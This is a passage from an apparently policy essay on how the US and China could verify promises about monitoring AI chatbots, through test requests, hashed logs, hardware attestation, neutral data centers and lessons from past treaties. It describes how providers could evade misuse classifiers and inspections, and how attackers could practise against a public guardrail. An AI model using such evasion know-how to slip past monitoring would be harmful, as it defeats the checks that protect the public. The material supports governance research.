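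Sales records help somewhat. Of about 20 million advanced AI chips in the world, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but roughly a million of the rest.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether a government could hide a data center under water. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies know how to build one there, so a government that hired such a company would give more people the chance to expose the project.

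Hidden data centers are a serious problem for a treaty to slow AI down, because a country could secretly train a better model in one. They matter less for monitoring private users, because a chatbot company needs customers and can't easily advertise to thousands of strangers while hiding from foreign inspectors. The exception is a small service that criminals hear about by word of mouth. It might need only a few dozen chips, so satellites wouldn't find it, but the police might, and both governments would want it closed.

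Baker and colleagues limit most of their methods to uses that occupy thousands of chips for months, but they acknowledge that a frontier model may be dangerous even when few people use it.

### Sending test requests

Inspectors could begin testing hosted services now, at little expense, by opening ordinary accounts and sending requests that should trigger an alert. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a technical paper on checking AI services, notes that customers can't see what runs behind a provider's interface. Inspectors would see a refusal, but if they got an answer, they couldn't tell whether a classifier had read the exchange.

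The inspectors could get around this by asking afterward for the records of their own requests. Those records would contain only what the inspectors had typed, so no other user would lose privacy. To stop the provider from inventing records later, the agreement could require it to hand over a digital fingerprint of its log every hour. A fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from the log that doesn't reveal its contents. If anyone changes even one letter of the log, the fingerprint no longer matches.

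Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of a declared service runs without monitoring, perhaps because some of its machines have old software, and that each test request reaches a random part of the service. Each request has a 95% chance of missing the unmonitored part, so the chance that 60 requests all miss it is 0.95 to the 60th power, or just under 5%. Inspectors who send 60 requests therefore have about a 95% chance of finding the gap. If only 1% of the service is unmonitored, they need about 300 requests for the same chance.

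They don't have to send all the requests at once. With sixty requests a month, they would have a 45% chance of finding a 1% gap in the first month and a more than 99.9% chance over a year. Even a small team would very probably catch a company that left a gap open for long.

The calculation depends on the requests being random, and a dishonest provider would try to prevent that. It might turn monitoring off only for favored customers, in a part of the service that an inspector's account would never reach. It might also recognize inspectors by their questions or internet addresses and treat them more strictly than anyone else, though Baker and colleagues think recognizing tests may be difficult. The calculation also doesn't cover machines that the provider never declared.

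Inspectors would have difficulty opening the accounts in both countries. Chinese services tie accounts to real identities, so American inspectors would probably need the Chinese government's help to get them, and that government could then tell companies which accounts to treat with care. Chinese inspectors would have a different problem with Anthropic, which bans Chinese customers. If each government supplied the accounts and kept them secret from its companies, the tests would catch a company that was deceiving its own government, but not one that its government was helping to cheat.

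Timing how long a provider takes to suspend a test account, as suggested earlier for Moonshot, would also give some idea of whether anyone acts on alerts. An inspector who kept returning with increasingly worrying questions would have to warn someone in the police beforehand, because the provider's report might otherwise start a real police search. The police could then confirm that they received the report.

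### Inspectors, resident evaluators and whistleblowers

An inspector inside the building could learn much more than a customer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI rules, rates periodic or surprise inspections as "currently deployable", but they take a lot of labor and can't monitor continuously. The most demanding kind of audit, which combines short-notice visits with hardware tests and constant checks for deception, isn't yet feasible.

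Resident evaluators would solve part of this problem because they would stay at the company. Amodei's September plan would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and a company could arrange this as soon as it had found people it trusted. An evaluator with this access could watch the queue of flagged conversations, see how many reviewers were working, and notice if the classifier was off for a weekend.

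The United States and the Soviet Union accepted resident inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They mainly checked what left the plants, which let each country protect most of what happened inside. An evaluator with an employee's access to Anthropic or DeepSeek would see far more, and neither government is likely to give the other's officials that access. Citizens of third countries might be acceptable, and Baker and colleagues suggest hiring them to interview staff.

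Whistleblowers could expose cheating without any new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its 2023 model GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models, so a company that cheated during development would have to keep many people quiet. Fewer people work on monitoring, but they would notice cheating quickly. For example, a reviewer who normally reads 40 flagged conversations a day would see if they stopped arriving.

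Employees also need a safe way to speak. Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, with questions limited to what the agreement covers, as well as anonymous reports and financial rewards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, adds protection and asylum for whistleblowers, and has the US and China each run their own verification effort. Asylum might persuade a Chinese engineer to talk, but it would do little to protect family who stayed behind, and Beijing would probably see the offer as an invitation to spy. I expect whistleblowing to work better in the United States than in China, which would give American officials a reason to complain that the checks were lopsided.

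Intelligence agencies will try to check the other country's monitoring regardless of what the agreement says, and they don't need permission. But an agency that learns from an informant that a company has stopped reading its alerts may be unable to prove it publicly without exposing the informant. The draft treaty borrows a Cold War rule under which each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of observation. It would be much harder to get a company to promise not to interfere with hackers in its network.

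### Signed records from the hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't look into. The processor can then sign a statement about which program ran there. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies this to a guardrail, a program that checks what goes into and comes out of an AI agent. For a chatbot's classifier, the method would work roughly like this:

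1. The provider loads a known classifier and its own secret model into the sealed area.
2. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software that controls them.
3. A user's request passes through the classifier, and the model answers.
4. The processor signs a statement that contains the software's fingerprint and a fingerprint of the exchange.
5. An inspector compares the software's fingerprint with the one he expects.

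The inspector learns that the agreed classifier handled this exchange, and the provider doesn't have to show him its model. He doesn't learn whether the classifier works well. The guardrail is public in the original design, which would be a drawback here because attackers could practice against it.

The inspector must also trust the processor and know which software it is running. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that he needs to be able to rebuild the sealed software from its source code, or he will know only that some fixed program is running, not which one. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the processor's signature is only as trustworthy as the chip maker's system for issuing it. This is a serious obstacle between the US and China, because Beijing would have to believe statements signed by Nvidia's chips and Washington would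 have to believe those signed by Huawei's.

The chips' security record isn't reassuring either. Intel counted 55 weaknesses discovered in 2024 in security features of this kind, across its own products and those of its competitor AMD. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

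Both governments might find it easier to trust a separate, simpler device that they had designed and examined together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all the data that passes between a data center's AI computers and the outside world, much as the inspectors in Votkinsk monitored what left the missile plant. Harack and colleagues think governments could build and install devices outside the AI chips in perhaps only several months of focused work, whereas new security features inside the chips would take years to spread. But they say nobody yet knows how difficult or expensive it would be to record all this traffic on a large scale.

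Mathematical proofs would avoid the need to trust hardware, but the strongest ones are still far too slow. In a comparison from *TensorCommitments* (2026), a small language model took about 10 seconds to produce an answer, and a full proof took another 803 seconds. The paper's own method takes a tenth of a second but doesn't prove that the whole answer is correct. Only the faster kind of method is practical for a service with ten million requests a day.

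### Checking logs without reading them

A provider's logs contain users' medical questions, business plans, and perhaps diplomats' searches. They also show which requests get past the classifier, which would help an attacker. American companies would fear for their trade secrets, and Chinese law restricts giving personal data to foreign authorities. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which produced the Oxford report, notes that a check suitable for road traffic figures may be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula.

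Harack and colleagues propose a way around this. Applied to monitoring, it would go as follows:

1. The provider gives the inspector a fingerprint of every record, including the request, the classifier's score and any reviewer's decision.
2. The inspector then picks a few hundred records at random. Because he chooses after receiving the fingerprints, the provider can't prepare a clean sample.
3. The provider sends those records, encrypted, to a neutral data center that both countries guard, perhaps in a third country.
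4. A program that both sides have examined confirms that the records match their fingerprints, runs the classifier again, and looks for a reviewer's decision on each flagged exchange.
5. Only the result leaves the building, for instance "297 of 300 records passed".

The inspector never sees a conversation. Step 4 is technically difficult because AI models can give slightly different results when they run the same input twice. *DiFR* (2025) offers a way to tell these harmless differences from meaningful ones. The method already works on openly available models, so it would be easiest to use if the classifier were one.

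Parts of the scheme have had small trials. Britain's AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic, using the sealed areas of existing chips. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a sealed AI service that can send the provider a signed report about a conversation. In one test, the report left out the secret the user had typed. Such a report is close to an alert that protects an innocent user's privacy, but the model itself selected what to leave out, and it might select badly next time. The user could also read the report, which is fair to an innocent person but warns a guilty one.

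The neutral data center doesn't exist. Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but they acknowledge that there is no publicly known, robust solution to its security problems. It would hold samples of both countries' most sensitive conversations, so it might be the most attractive target for spies in the world. Harack and colleagues suggest letting each side destroy the data center's memory in an emergency.

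Even a perfect version would leave two gaps. The provider could omit some requests from the log, so inspectors would still need a device at the gate or test requests to find the missing ones. The program could also confirm that a reviewer wrote "vaccine researcher, no action" but not that the reviewer had read the conversation or understood the biology. Inspectors could mix their own test conversations in with the flagged ones and measure how often reviewers judged them correctly.

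### What made earlier agreements work

Gates named nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the ozone treaty as precedents for a new organization. Each had an advantage that made checking easier, and AI monitoring has only some of those advantages.

**Nuclear inspections.** The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of nuclear material, visits sites, installs cameras and takes samples from the surroundings. This works because inspectors can weigh uranium and because working with it leaves traces. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines what each of the agency's methods could offer AI governance. Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, since they are physical and few companies can make them. But the chips that run monitored and unmonitored chatbots are identical, so inspectors could not tell from a chip which kind it runs.

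The nuclear bargain also differs politically from what Gates wants. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections partly in return for help with nuclear energy. The United States and China, as recognized nuclear powers, open only some civilian sites to inspectors, and do so voluntarily. On AI, they would have to accept checks that they have mostly avoided on nuclear technology.

**Aviation.** The UN's aviation agency audits governments rather than airlines, to see whether their regulators apply the common safety standards. The United States also does its own assessments, and if a country's regulator fails, that country's airlines can't add flights to American airports. Harack and colleagues mention this kind of indirect checking as an option for AI. American auditors would examine how China's internet regulator supervises Alibaba, without entering Alibaba's offices. That suits Beijing's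 insistence on sovereignty, but it assumes the regulator is honest. That assumption is safer in aviation because a crash is hard to hide, whereas a missed alert may never come to light.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Fairly few companies made them, substitutes were becoming available, members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the phase-out. Countries report their own production, but scientists can also measure the chemicals in the air. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising again, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell.

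The CFC-11 case is an encouraging sign that China will act when foreigners have good evidence of a violation. But foreign scientists could measure CFC-11 in the atmosphere, and they have no similar way to detect unmonitored chatbot conversations. The closest substitute would be a regular public program of test requests whose results any scientist could repeat.

**The Biological Weapons Convention** is the precedent closest to Gates's main fear, and it has no inspections. Negotiators spent years on a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that it wouldn't catch cheats and would endanger biodefense work and companies' trade secrets. Either government could make the same objections to opening its AI developers' logs.

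In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He didn't explain how it would work. An AI system might compare scientific papers, equipment sales and satellite pictures to identify laboratories worth inspecting. People would still have to inspect them, and Russia or China would want to know who had trained the system. Still, the proposal shows that Trump, who opposes "globalist" regulation, isn't against verification in principle when the danger is biological.

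### Which promises the governments could check

Cheap monitoring reduces the assurance each government needs, so imperfect checks may be enough for hosted models. An agreement that restricted open-weight models would make cheating more tempting, so it would need better checks.

| Promise | When the other country could check it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted models refuse clearly dangerous requests | Now | Test requests |
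| Companies close the accounts of persistent attackers | Now, if inspectors can get ordinary accounts | Test users who return with worse questions |
| Developers wait before publishing weights | Now | The release dates are public |
| Open models lack dangerous biological knowledge | Partly now | Anyone can download and question them, though testers may miss something |
| Governments declare their largest data centers | Mostly now, unless someone hides one | Satellites and sales records |
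| Every request at a declared data center goes through the agreed classifier | After some years of work | Signed records, devices at the gate and a neutral data center |
| Reviewers examine the alerts | Partly now; more fully after some years | Resident evaluators, whistleblowers and later the neutral data center |
| No small hidden service exists | Only by trust, helped by police work | – |
| Intelligence agencies don't use unmonitored copies to attack the other country | Only by trust | – |
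| Governments don't use the logs to pursue critics | Only by trust | – |

Nobody can monitor open-weight models after release, but they are the easiest to inspect before or at release. American and British testers needed no Chinese permission to examine Kimi K3. The two governments could therefore begin with promises about published models and test requests sent to hosted ones, while engineers worked on the devices and the neutral data center. Harack and colleagues recommend introducing checks gradually because both sides will make mistakes at first.
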